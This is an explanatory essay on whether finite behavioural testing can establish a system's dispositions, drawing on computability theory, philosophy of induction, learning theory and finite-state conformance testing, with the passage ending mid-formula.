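# Can finite behavioural testing establish a system's dispositions? Decision procedures, approximation and inductive risk

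## What it means to establish a disposition by testing

Behavioural testing means giving a system inputs and observing what it does. Programmers test software this way before they release it, and engineers test circuits. A tester usually wants to know how the system will behave later, on inputs that nobody has tried, but can try only finitely many inputs. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore asked, in different vocabularies, whether finitely many observations can establish how a system would behave in every case. Their answers conflict, partly because some of them mean different things by "establish".

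### Systems, inputs and states

In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) define a system as anything capable of exhibiting observable behaviour, such as an operating system, a digital circuit or a vending machine. An input is what the tester does to the system, and an output is what the tester then observes. The system is a black box if the tester knows it only through these inputs and outputs. In their simplest model, a system is a set of pairs of numbers, where each pair gives an input and an output that may follow it. The system is deterministic if no input is paired with more than one output.

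A vending machine shows what this simple model leaves out. Suppose a chocolate bar costs two coins, and the machine takes one coin at a time and has a refund button.

| State of the machine | Customer inserts a coin | Customer presses refund |
|---|---|---|
| Holds no coin | No output; the machine now holds one coin | No output; no change |
| Holds one coin | A bar drops; the machine is ready for the next sale | The coin comes back; the machine holds no coin |

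A customer inserts a coin and gets nothing, then inserts an identical coin and gets a bar. The outputs differ because the machine carried something over from the first coin. A system's state is whatever it carries over from past inputs that affects its next output. An observer who ignored state and recorded only pairs of inputs and outputs would list both "coin, nothing" and "coin, bar", and might well conclude that the machine behaves at random, although the table determines every output.

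In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described machines of this kind with two tables, one for the next state and one for the output. His example is a wheel with three positions that moves to the next position every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in only one of the positions. An observer who sees only the lamp can't tell, when it is dark, which of the other two positions the wheel is in. To find out where the wheel stood, the observer has to release the lever and count the clicks until the lamp comes on. Anyone who has the tables and the starting state can predict everything that follows, but the tables may be very large. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states. He added that observation does not normally reveal whether a machine contains a random element, since a machine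 that used the digits of π to make its choices would look much the same.

### A box to test

The example used throughout is a box that takes a sixteen-digit decimal number and returns another number two seconds later. It is modelled on a small program that Turing wrote for the Manchester computer. Suppose for now that the box is deterministic and has no internal state that affects its output, so the same input always gives the same output.

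If numbers may begin with zeros, the box has 10^16 possible inputs. At two seconds each, trying them all would take about 630 million years. A tester who worked without a break for 23 days would try a million, or one in ten billion. If the box did have a state, even trying every input would not be enough by itself, because the reply to a number might depend on which numbers came before it.

A finite test is a procedure that observes finitely many inputs and outputs and then gives a verdict, for instance that the box never replies with zero. The run of 630 million years counts as a finite test, though it isn't feasible. Some arguments about testing depend on whether a test must be feasible or only finite.

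### Dispositions, records and laws

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, the breaking its manifestation, and the blow that would cause the breaking its stimulus. Friend and Kimpton-Nye stress in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023) that an object may have a disposition it never manifests, and this makes dispositions awkward to define.

Defining "fragile" as "if someone strikes it, it breaks" fails in elementary logic, where an "if… then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An iron pot that nobody ever strikes would therefore count as fragile. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define dispositions without referring to what would happen, offered a more careful rule for solubility: if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule leaves open whether a lump of sugar that stays dry is soluble. Carnap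 accepted this consequence, but a tester hardly could, since the dry lump is the untested case the tester wants to know about.

Philosophers then turned to conditionals about what would happen. The simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine all endorsed according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), runs as follows:

> An object is disposed to do R when S happens if and only if it would do R if S happened.

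On this analysis, saying that the box is disposed to give an even reply to the number 4,000,000,000,000,000 means that it would give an even reply if someone entered that number. The claim can be true today even if nobody has ever entered the number or ever will.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples, and they bear on testing because they all arise at the moment when the stimulus is applied. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire with a device attached that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis makes it live, yet as it lies there it is dead. A fragile glass in thick packing material presents the reverse difficulty, since it would survive a blow. Friend and Kimpton-Nye treat a poison and its antidote in the same way, with an equation whose variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

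harm = poisonous × swallowed × (1 − antidote)

If the antidote is present, the last factor is 0 and no harm follows, however poisonous the substance is. A tester who did not know about the antidote would conclude that the poison was safe.

Some philosophers answer by repairing the analysis. David Lewis, for example, required the object to keep some intrinsic property long enough for that property and the stimulus together to cause the behaviour. This solves the problem of the wire, which would have to become live first, but critics doubt that it solves the problem of the glass. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen instead defend the simple analysis. On their account, the packed glass has the disposition to break when struck without its packing, but lacks the disposition to break when struck. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but Choi and Gundersen's answer is more convenient for testing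 because it includes the circumstances explicitly in the condition. A disposition, then, is what a system would do under stated conditions, including conditions that never arise.

Everyday words such as "fragile" or "courageous" do not state a stimulus and manifestation, and these are hard to supply. A glass may shatter when struck, but a house of cards is also fragile, and it collapses instead. "The box is reliable" does not state them either. Before anyone can test that claim, someone has to specify which replies the box should give to which inputs, and in which state.

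A disposition is also different from a record of past behaviour. The box's record lists the numbers people have entered and the replies they received. Two boxes may have identical records a million lines long and still reply differently to the next number. A new box has no record but already has all the dispositions it will ever have. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that any sample shows that a system does certain things, but a tester cannot infer from it that the system does nothing else. The tester would also need to know that the sample was exhaustive, which black-box testing alone cannot show.

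All the box's dispositions taken together amount to what Turing called laws of behaviour. He introduced the phrase in reply to an argument that people cannot be machines, because a machine has a complete set of rules, whereas nobody can write down rules that tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when red and green traffic lights come on together. Turing agreed about the rules but thought that the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, is a precept that a person can know and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and it holds without the person consulting a precept. People could therefore lack complete rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour. Turing added that no amount of observation would entitle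 anyone to declare that there are no such laws.

A law of behaviour, in this sense, is a regularity that determines what a system does in given circumstances, whether or not anyone knows or follows it. For the decimal box, it might be a short formula or a table with 10^16 lines. The tester wants to establish either the whole law or some general fact about it, such as that no input produces the reply zero.

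### Four meanings of "establish"

In the strictest sense, testing establishes a disposition when the observations, together with what the tester already knows, deductively prove the claim by ruling out every possibility in which it is false. How much the observations prove depends heavily on the hypothesis class, which is the set of systems or rules that the tester treats as possible before testing. If the class contains every rule, a tester who has tried all the inputs but one has proved nothing about the last. But a single query proves all 10^16 replies if the tester already knows that the box adds a fixed number to its input and drops any seventeenth digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines entailment relative to a set of hypotheses: observations entail a hypothesis when it is the only member of the set consistent with them.

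A decision procedure is a method that always stops and gives the correct yes or no answer for every system in a stated class. A proof, by contrast, concerns one system and one body of evidence. Suppose a box has unlimited memory and a tester asks whether it will ever reply with zero. The tester can wait for a zero and answer "yes" when it comes, but if it never comes, the tester can never answer "no", so waiting is not a decision procedure. For the box without a state, trying every input is a decision procedure, although it would take 630 million years.

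Identification in the limit is a weaker standard. The investigator guesses after every observation, and succeeds if the guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, whichever possibility is true. The idea goes back to work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s. In the encyclopedia's first example, an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black guesses that they are until she sees one of another colour. If she does see one, her guesses are right from then on. If all the ravens she will ever see are black, she is right from the start but never finds out that she is, which William James described by saying that "no bell tolls". A colleague who refused to go beyond the evidence would never make a mistake, but he would also never answer the question if all the ravens were black.

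Guessing of this kind can succeed even when no finite record could refute any of the candidates. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any number of black swans seen so far might be exceptions, but an investigator who changes her guess whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far count against it will eventually settle on the right answer, because there are only finitely many exceptions. The general theorem is that a reliable method exists exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of alternatives, any of which observation would refute if it were false. For the white swans, the list is "at most one is black", "at most two are black", and so on. The theorem does not give a time by which the guesses will be right.

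The fourth meaning is probabilistic. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) asked what a learner can acquire from examples in a reasonable number of steps, and his standard is now called "probably approximately correct". As the blog post *A theory of the learnable* (2018) restates it, the learner sees examples drawn from some probability distribution over the cases where the true answer is yes. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it must then produce a rule that never answers yes wrongly and whose missed cases have a total probability of at most 1/h. We can choose h, but the running time may grow only moderately as h grows. With h = 100, the learner has at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a rule that misses at most one case in a hundred.

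"Probably" allows for the chance that the examples were an unlucky draw, and "approximately" allows for the cases that the rule gets wrong even when the draw was fair. Both are relative to the distribution the examples came from. The more general form of the standard permits mistaken yeses as well as mistaken noes, and "approximately" can then allow errors on a large number of inputs. If every input to the decimal box is equally likely, a rule that is wrong one time in a hundred may be wrong on about a hundred trillion (10^14) inputs.

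Much of the disagreement over finite testing comes from confusing these meanings. Suppose an engineer says that a million good replies have established that the box is sound, meaning that it very probably misbehaves on only a tiny share of inputs like those tested. A critic objects that the next reply could be bad. The critic is right, but the objection counts against a claim of deductive proof, which the engineer never made. People can also confuse the meanings in the other direction, by treating a proof that a method will eventually reach the truth as a reason to trust its answer today.

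### Four views

There are roughly four positions on finite testing, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The most pessimistic is that no finite test is enough to establish a disposition. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, argue that in practice nobody can decide even a simple, well-defined function. Some computer scientists hold that finite tests are enough when the tester can put a limit on the system's number of states. Others think it is a mistake to demand certainty, and that passed tests give graded support to a claim about untested cases, as evidence does in the rest of science. The fourth position is that accepting any such result carries a risk of error, which philosophers of science call inductive risk, and that whoever accepts it has to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

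## The case that no finite test is enough

The most pessimistic of these views rests on a short proof. In *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015) set out to show that no number of questions lets a tester deduce that a black box can solve a given problem. They adapted the use theorem, a standard result of computability theory. By this theorem, a computation that stops has used only finitely many facts, so it would have ended in the same way if the facts it didn't use had been different.

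### The proof

The box takes a string of symbols and outputs 1 or 0. The correct output is 1 for strings in a fixed set A and 0 for all others. The observer can look up the correct output for any string and can choose each string to test based on the earlier outputs. After finitely many tests, the observer must either accept the box, declaring that its output is correct for every string, or reject it. The claim is that every observer is wrong about some box.

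1. An observer who rejects every box is wrong about the box that always replies correctly. So suppose that the observer accepts at least one box, g.
2. Before accepting g, the observer asked about finitely many strings. If g got any of them wrong, accepting it was already a mistake. So suppose that g got them all right.
3. Choose a string y that the observer did not ask about. Let f be a box that replies to y wrongly and to every other string exactly as g does.
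4. Faced with f, the observer gets the same first reply as from g, so asks the same second question, and so on to the end. The two records are identical, and the observer accepts f. Since f is wrong about y, the observer is wrong about f.

For a small example, let the strings be whole numbers and let A be the even numbers. The observer asks five questions.

| Number | Right reply | Box g | Box f |
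|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 (not asked) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A sixth question about 12 would expose f, but a box that errs only on 14 would then pass.

Suppose the box accepts only the ten digits from 0 to 9, so that there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible boxes. Testing five digits eliminates 992 of them and leaves 32, only one of which follows the rule. An observer who accepts every box that passes is right about 993 of the 1,024, but 31 of the 32 accepted boxes are faulty. Those 32 boxes cover every possible combination of replies to the five untested digits. Unless the observer has some reason to think certain boxes are more likely than others, passing the test gives no evidence about those replies.

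Maguire and colleagues compare their argument to the diagonal proof that Turing published in 1936, and think Turing probably knew the general idea. The likeness is fairly loose. Turing's proof depends on a machine that must process its own description, and its conclusion is about what machines can compute. The argument about the observer relies only on the observer stopping, so it applies equally to an observer of unlimited intelligence.

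Choosing the questions at random does not help much. Suppose the observer asks at most a million randomly chosen questions. Each string has some probability of being asked, and these probabilities add up to at most a million. Since there are infinitely many strings, however small a positive probability we choose, some string is less likely than that to be asked. A box that errs only on such a string will almost always pass.

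### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Philosophers had reached related conclusions with different arguments. In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that we can suppose without contradiction that bread, which has always nourished people, will fail to do so tomorrow. Anyone who expects it to nourish them assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify that assumption. Logic can't rule out a change in the course of nature, because we can conceive of one. And anyone who argues from experience that the assumption will keep working because it has worked so far is already relying on it.

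The altered box illustrates the first part of Hume's argument. The second part is a problem for a tester who wants to dismiss the altered box by claiming that boxes of this make have always behaved uniformly. That claim is itself a generalisation from the finitely many boxes and replies people have observed.

Nelson Goodman found that even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still don't know which regularities will continue. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a chosen time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t and found to be green is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, and each extends a regularity that has held without exception. But the first implies that an emerald not examined until after t will be green, while the second implies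 that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things examined before t that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", and could call "green" artificial for the same reason. In the box example, "replies 1 to the even numbers" corresponds to "green", and "replies 1 to the even numbers except 12" to "grue".

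Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, the answer that agrees with her past usage is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions.

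Kripke's sceptic allows complete knowledge of the woman's past behaviour and of her mind, so his challenge does not depend on the limits of observation. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke rejected the natural answer that she was disposed to say 125. He argued that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in, and that she is also disposed to make mistakes, so what she would say does not determine what she ought to say.

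A person testing a calculator has an easier task, at least if someone has specified that it should add. There is a fact about what the calculator would reply to 68 and 57, and the tester can find it out by entering them. But no record of sums of numbers below 57 shows whether the calculator computes plus or quus, and even after the tester checks 68 and 57, another function will fit every sum tested so far and differ from addition for larger numbers.

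### One failure and many successes

A box that replies 0 to the number 10 does not follow the even-number rule, whatever it replies to other numbers, but a reply of 1 does not show that it follows the rule, because infinitely many faulty boxes would give the same reply. Torabi Dashti and Basin, who took their idea of refutation from Karl Popper's account of testable theories, worked out which requirements have this asymmetry.

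They distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A prohibition forbids some behaviour, such as committing a malformed transaction to a database, while an obligation requires a system to be capable of some behaviour, such as letting the user commit transactions. Removing behaviours from a system never breaks a prohibition, and adding them never breaks an obligation. They prove that a requirement must be a prohibition if black-box tests can expose every system that violates it, and an obligation if such tests can confirm every system that satisfies it. Only trivial requirements, which all systems satisfy or none do, are both. So without further assumptions, black-box tests cannot both expose every violation and confirm every success for any other requirement.

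The best-known statement of the asymmetry is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's, that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason was that programs have far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin give a different reason, which would hold even if a tester could run infinitely many tests. Suppose someone has entered every possible number into a box and never received a zero. If the box contains a random element, it might still return zero the next time someone enters one of those numbers.

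They also point out that Dijkstra's remark is true only if a bug is something the system does but shouldn't. If the bug is a missing feature, tests can show that the bug is absent but not that it is present. A toy fortune-telling ball that must be able to answer "ask again later" meets the requirement as soon as it gives that answer once, but no number of other answers proves that it is incapable of giving it.

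In practice, testers conclude that a feature is missing when they try it and get the wrong result. A coffee machine that takes a coin and produces no coffee has failed, whereas a slot machine that takes a coin and pays nothing may be working correctly. Torabi Dashti and Basin explain the difference by our assumption that the coffee machine is deterministic. That assumption is usually reasonable, but black-box tests cannot verify it. Determinism is a prohibition on giving two different replies to the same input, so tests can refute it but never prove it. Maguire and colleagues grant the tester this assumption by treating the box as a function, and they prove that even a box with no random element can mislead the observer.

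The slogan that one failure is enough to refute a claim also needs qualifying. Refuting determinism takes two observations, and refuting the claim that a curve is a circle may take four, because three points on some other curve may also lie on a circle. Some violations never show up in a finite record. If a box may reply with zero to finitely many inputs but not to infinitely many, a million zeros do not show that it has broken the rule. Or suppose that a box prints its replies digit by digit and must always print a number strictly smaller than √2. If it prints √2 itself, it breaks the rule, but whatever digits the tester has seen so far, such as 1.4142, could also begin a permitted number. If the rule forbade only numbers larger than √2, finitely many digits would be enough to reveal any violation.

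### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on there being a string the observer has not tried, and if there are infinitely many strings, there always is one. But an observer who tried every input to the decimal box would leave no input on which its replies could be altered. Maguire and colleagues stress that every machine anyone can build is finite. A Turing machine, with its endless tape and error-free head, exists only in mathematics. Strictly, then, their proof is about mathematical functions, while their conclusion is about what people can decide in practice. This gap is easy to close, because the argument works for any box with at least one more input than the observer has time to try. For the decimal box, the conclusion becomes that no test is enough if it leaves out even one input. This is weaker than "no finite test is enough", but it covers every test anyone could carry out.

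The proof also assumes that the altered box is possible. It places no restriction on the hypothesis class, so every assignment of 1s and 0s to strings counts as a box the observer might be facing. If the observer knew that the reply depended only on the last digit, ten questions would be enough, since a box that erred on 12 would also err on 2. Those who think finite tests suffice for systems with a known limit on their number of states reject this assumption for those systems.

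The third premise is that the verdict must be right for every function. An observer who is wrong about even one box fails. The observer also may not avoid error by answering "undecided" instead of accepting a sound box. Maguire and colleagues do not recommend such a strict standard for ordinary purposes, and they go on to argue that intelligence is testable but not decidable.

### The demand for a decision procedure

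Access to a system's program does not solve this problem in general. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes has a given property. The result applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

The reason is that such a procedure could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Turing's work had already shown to be impossible. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program, whether it follows the even-number rule. Given any program P, we write a new program Q that, when it receives a number, first runs P and ignores the result. If P finishes, Q then replies with 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, so it follows the rule. If P runs for ever, Q never replies, so it does not follow the rule. We could therefore learn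 whether P finishes by applying the procedure to Q.

Rice's theorem differs from the argument about the observer in two ways. First, a program's text determines what it will do with every input, so the theorem limits what a mechanical procedure can extract from the text, whereas the five replies in the example leave the sixth open for any observer. Second, the theorem allows for success with particular programs. For example, a reader can see without a general procedure that a two-line program that divides by two and checks the remainder follows the even-number rule. Torabi Dashti and Basin note that source code analysis can prove that certain behaviours are absent, which black-box tests cannot do.

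Knowledge does not seem to require a general decision procedure. Mathematicians prove that particular programs are correct, and it would be odd to deny that they know what they have proved, even though no procedure decides correctness for all programs. If the pessimist argued only that testers lack such a procedure, the argument would count against mathematicians too. It must also rely on the fact that observations of a black box, unlike the text of a program, leave open how the system would reply to untested inputs.

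Linguistics had a similar dispute. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky considered what a general theory of language should provide for a linguist who has a body of recorded sentences. The most ambitious aim was a discovery procedure, a mechanical method for constructing the grammar from the sentences. A decision procedure, in Chomsky's narrower use of the term, would determine from the sentences whether a proposed grammar was the best one for that language. An evaluation procedure would determine from the sentences which of two proposed grammars was better.

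Chomsky thought it unreasonable to ask for more than an evaluation procedure. Other sciences have no mechanical method for arriving at theories, and he thought linguists could reach a grammar by intuition or guesswork, as long as they could then compare it with its rivals. The box's tester would then ask whether the even-number rule accounts for the replies better than "even, except for 12", rather than whether the replies prove it. Most people would say it does, because it is simpler. However, Goodman's argument about "grue" and "bleen" suggests that simplicity may be only a matter of vocabulary, and showing that one theory is better than another does not show that it is true.

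### Success in the limit

Identification in the limit guarantees the truth, but only eventually. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and applied this standard to a learner who receives them one at a time, in any order, and has to identify the language.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves Gold's best-known result, a negative one, with an argument that resembles the one about the observer. Suppose the sentences are numbers, and the possible languages are "the numbers up to 1", "the numbers up to 2" and so on, together with "all numbers". An adversary presents the number 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses "up to 1", then presents 1s and 2s until the learner guesses "up to 2", then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary stays at that stage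 forever, and the learner fails to identify that language. If the learner always makes the expected guess, every number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all numbers", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on that answer.

Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to every learner, whatever its biases or memory, and that the difficulty comes from the range of possible languages. A learner who always guesses the same language trivially learns that language. Likewise, an observer who is certain in advance that the box follows the even-number rule, and happens to be right, needs no test.

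The learner in this example is told only which numbers belong to the language. Someone testing a black box has an advantage, because they can ask about any number and may get the answer "no". Gold called a source of both kinds of answer an informant. With an informant, the learner can start by guessing "all numbers" and drop that guess as soon as some number turns out not to belong. More generally, a learner with a list of candidates that can be checked against the data can always guess the first one that fits. Every wrong candidate before the right one eventually conflicts with an answer, so the learner eventually reaches the right one and stays with it. Gold showed that, with an informant, a computable learner can identify any language in the very large class called primitive recursive, for which a program can check membership using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. No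 computable learner can identify every language for which some program can decide membership.

The question in the 2015 proof is much easier than identifying an arbitrary function, because the observer only has to say whether the box follows one given rule. The ornithologist's method for ravens works here too. The observer tries 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and says "it follows the rule" until a reply is wrong. Whatever the box's function, the verdict changes at most once and is eventually right. No finite test can settle the question, but this simple method settles it in the limit. It can do so because the claim that the box follows the rule is refutable, in the sense used in the theorem described earlier, which Kevin Kelly proves in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

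As with the ravens, the observer may never find out that the verdict is final. Johnson shows that a deadline would remove most of what Gold's standard gains. Suppose a learner must settle on a language by the nth sentence, and two of the possible languages share some sentences. An adversary can fill the first n places with shared sentences, repeating them if necessary, and then continue with whichever language the learner has not chosen. Likewise, if the observer of the box must decide after n questions, the original proof applies again.

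Wesley Salmon made the related criticism that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A method can predict throughout the first million green emeralds that the next one will be blue, provided that it eventually settles on the right answer. Learning theorists have replied by requiring more than convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes methods that also change their conjectures as seldom as possible, and applies them to Goodman's puzzle. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some time and blue afterwards. A method that conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears changes its conjecture at most once. One that begins by predicting that emeralds will turn blue after the third may have to change to "all green" when the fourth is green, and then change again if a blue one appears later. *The Logic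 of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* concludes more generally that efficient methods project "green" and not "grue".

This is a better answer to Goodman than an appeal to simplicity, because it does not depend on vocabulary. A speaker who used "grue" and "bleen" would count the same changes of mind. It does depend on the hypothesis class, and according to the encyclopedia, the same reasoning favours "grue" for some other sets of possible colour patterns. It also does not make the next emerald any more likely to be green. It justifies a policy for guessing, which may not be enough for a tester who has to decide today whether to rely on the box.

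Even unlimited observation would leave some questions open. Clark Glymour argued that some possible arrangements of the modules in a human mind would produce the same responses to every stimulus, so no amount of behavioural evidence could tell them apart. This is a problem for learning how a system works inside, but not necessarily for learning its dispositions, because two deterministic systems that would give the same reply in every case have the same dispositions to reply.

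A tester may want less than the whole law of behaviour. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) considers an agent that sees examples from an unknown language and has only to produce new ones, without identifying the language. For every countable list of candidate languages, including those that defeat Gold's learner, some agent eventually produces only correct new examples. The theorem covers only infinite languages, because generation requires an endless supply of new members. In the example with numbers, an agent that has seen members up to 50 can't know whether the language stops there, but the theorem excludes languages that stop.

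Results of this kind suggest that much of the pessimism comes from the choice of task and from insisting on the worst case. Johnson makes the second point about children. They learn their language from a normal environment within a few years, after perhaps 4.3 million sentences on one estimate, and no adversary chooses the order of those sentences. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth. This doesn't trouble calculator makers, because the truths in question are very unlike anything their customers enter.

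### What survives a weaker demand

Even if we no longer require a verdict that is certain and right for every function, the 2015 proof shows that correct replies entail nothing about an untested input unless the hypothesis class excludes the altered box. Anyone who draws a conclusion about untested inputs therefore also relies on an assumption, such as a limit on the number of states or a belief that later inputs will resemble the tested ones. The replies may refute such an assumption, but they cannot prove it if it is a general claim about what the box never does, as determinism is.

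A tester who settles for a probable conclusion still needs an assumption. If all 1,024 boxes in the ten-digit example are equally likely at the start, then 32 remain after five correct replies, and 16 of those give the right reply to any particular untested digit. The chance that the next reply will be correct is therefore one half, the same as before the test. To do better, the tester must start by giving more weight to the box that follows the rule, or to boxes whose replies are connected in some way, and the five correct replies cannot justify that initial weighting.

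How much this matters depends partly on where the box came from. An accidental fault that causes a wrong reply only at 12 is unlikely, and a tester might reasonably give it little weight. But a programmer who knew the five questions in advance could create that fault deliberately with one extra line of code, and the tester's record would look the same.

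## The case that finite tests suffice for systems of known size

A box could err only on the number 12 if each of its replies came from a separate entry in a long table. Such an isolated fault is harder to produce in a machine with few internal states, because the machine keeps returning to the same states and behaves the same way each time it returns to one. If a tester knows the maximum number of states the machine can have, a finite number of tests can prove how it would respond to input sequences of any length.

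### Machines with finitely many states

A finite-state machine has finitely many states, including one it starts in, and a table that gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. The vending machine in the introduction is one. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile, which starts out locked:

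| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; the turnstile unlocks | The bar holds; no change |
| Unlocked | No response; no change | The bar gives way; the turnstile locks |

The turnstile has only two inputs, but there are infinitely many sequences of them. A tester who knows a limit on the number of states doesn't have to try every sequence, because the replies to some determine the replies to all the others. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) states that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for systems without memory that have finitely many inputs, which includes the decimal box but not the turnstile. That is correct if "exhaustive" means trying everything.

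### Moore's two results

Edward Moore gave both sides of the argument in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His pessimistic result is that for any experiment on any machine, a different machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart. Vaandrager and Melse explain that this is because a machine may behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and differently after that.

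Suppose a faulty turnstile locks again when it receives a fourth coin in a row. Nobody will notice unless they insert four coins without pushing the bar. This turnstile needs four states: locked, and unlocked after one, two or three coins. If the fault came at the hundredth coin, it would need a hundred states. A machine that goes wrong only after a long sequence needs enough states to track how much of the sequence has arrived. A limit on the number of states therefore limits the length of the sequence needed to reveal a fault.

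Two states of a machine are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. Moore showed that for any two distinguishable states in a machine with n states, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs is enough to tell them apart.

We can show this by grouping states that give the same replies to every single input, then regrouping them by their replies to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Longer sequences can split groups but never merge them. Once adding an input splits no group, adding more won't split any either. For example, suppose that going from five inputs to six splits no group, but two states first differ on a sequence of seven. After the first of the seven inputs, the machine would be in one of two states that first differ on a sequence of six, which contradicts the supposition. The number of groups therefore rises with each added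 input until it stops for good. If any states are distinguishable, single inputs already produce at least two groups. A machine with n states can have at most n groups, so the splitting ends by length n − 1.

This gives a finite test. The specification is the machine the tester wants, and the implementation is the box on the bench. If the specification has n states and the implementation has at most m, we can treat their two tables as one machine with at most n + m states. If the two starting states are distinguishable, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs shows it, so trying every sequence of n + m − 1 inputs is enough. For the turnstile and an implementation with at most two states, there are eight sequences of three inputs each.

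The tester must also be able to return the implementation to its starting state between sequences. Moore showed that for some machines no single experiment can reveal the starting state, even though any two states can be distinguished. An input that distinguishes one pair of states may send both states of another pair to the same state, after which no further input can tell that second pair apart.

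### The W-method

Trying every sequence up to a certain length takes more tests than necessary. M. P. Vasilevskii found a more efficient procedure in 1973, and Chow (1978) described it independently in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*. Later writers call it the W-method. The tester reaches every state of the specification, tries every input there, and then applies a set of sequences, W, that identify the state the machine has moved to. For the turnstile, W contains only a single push, because the bar holds in one state and gives way in the other.

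The identifying step catches faults that a test can miss even when it covers every entry in the turnstile's table. Testers often stop once they have covered every entry, as the sequence push, coin, coin, push does. But a turnstile that fails to lock after letting someone through would pass that test, because the test ends before checking whether it locked. Chow calls a wrong next state a transfer error, and he gives examples in which even tests that cover every pair of consecutive steps miss such an error.

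Suppose first that the implementation has at most two states. The tester reaches the locked state by doing nothing and the unlocked state by inserting a coin. From each state, the tester tries each possible input, followed by the push that identifies the resulting state. Three tests remain after the tester drops any sequence that is just the beginning of a longer one.

| Test | Correct responses |
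|---|---|
| push, push | holds, holds |
| coin, coin, push | none, none, gives way |
| coin, push, push | none, gives way, holds |

If an implementation passes, the bar holds at the start and gives way after a coin, so the machine must be in a different state after the coin. By assumption it has only these two states. In the first test, the bar holds on the second push, so the first push must have left the machine in its starting state. In the second test, the bar gives way after two coins, so the second coin left it unlocked. In the third, the bar holds after someone has gone through, so the machine returned to its starting state. The tests have checked all four outputs and all four next states, so the implementation must respond correctly to every possible sequence of inputs.

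If the implementation may have three states, these tests are not enough. Imagine a turnstile that works for the first customer and then jams, so that later coins have no effect. It has a third state, "jammed", and it passes all three tests. The W-method deals with this by inserting every possible extra input before the identifying push. The result is six tests:

- push, push, push
- push, coin, push
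- coin, coin, coin, push
- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, push, coin, push
- coin, push, push, push

The fifth test exposes the jammed turnstile, since the second coin should have unlocked it.

In general, the tester inserts every sequence of up to m − n extra inputs. Chow's proof uses the same idea of splitting groups. W separates the states of any implementation that passes into at least n groups. If there are more states than groups, allowing one extra input before the identifying sequences adds at least one group, and each further input does the same until every state is in its own group. This takes at most m − n extra inputs, and the tester can then match each state with a state of the specification.

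The turnstile that locks on the fourth coin passes all six tests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the turnstile has four states and the tester wrongly assumed it had at most three.

### What the guarantee costs

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case total length of such a set of tests, for a machine with k inputs, as of the order of

> n³ × k^(m − n + 1)

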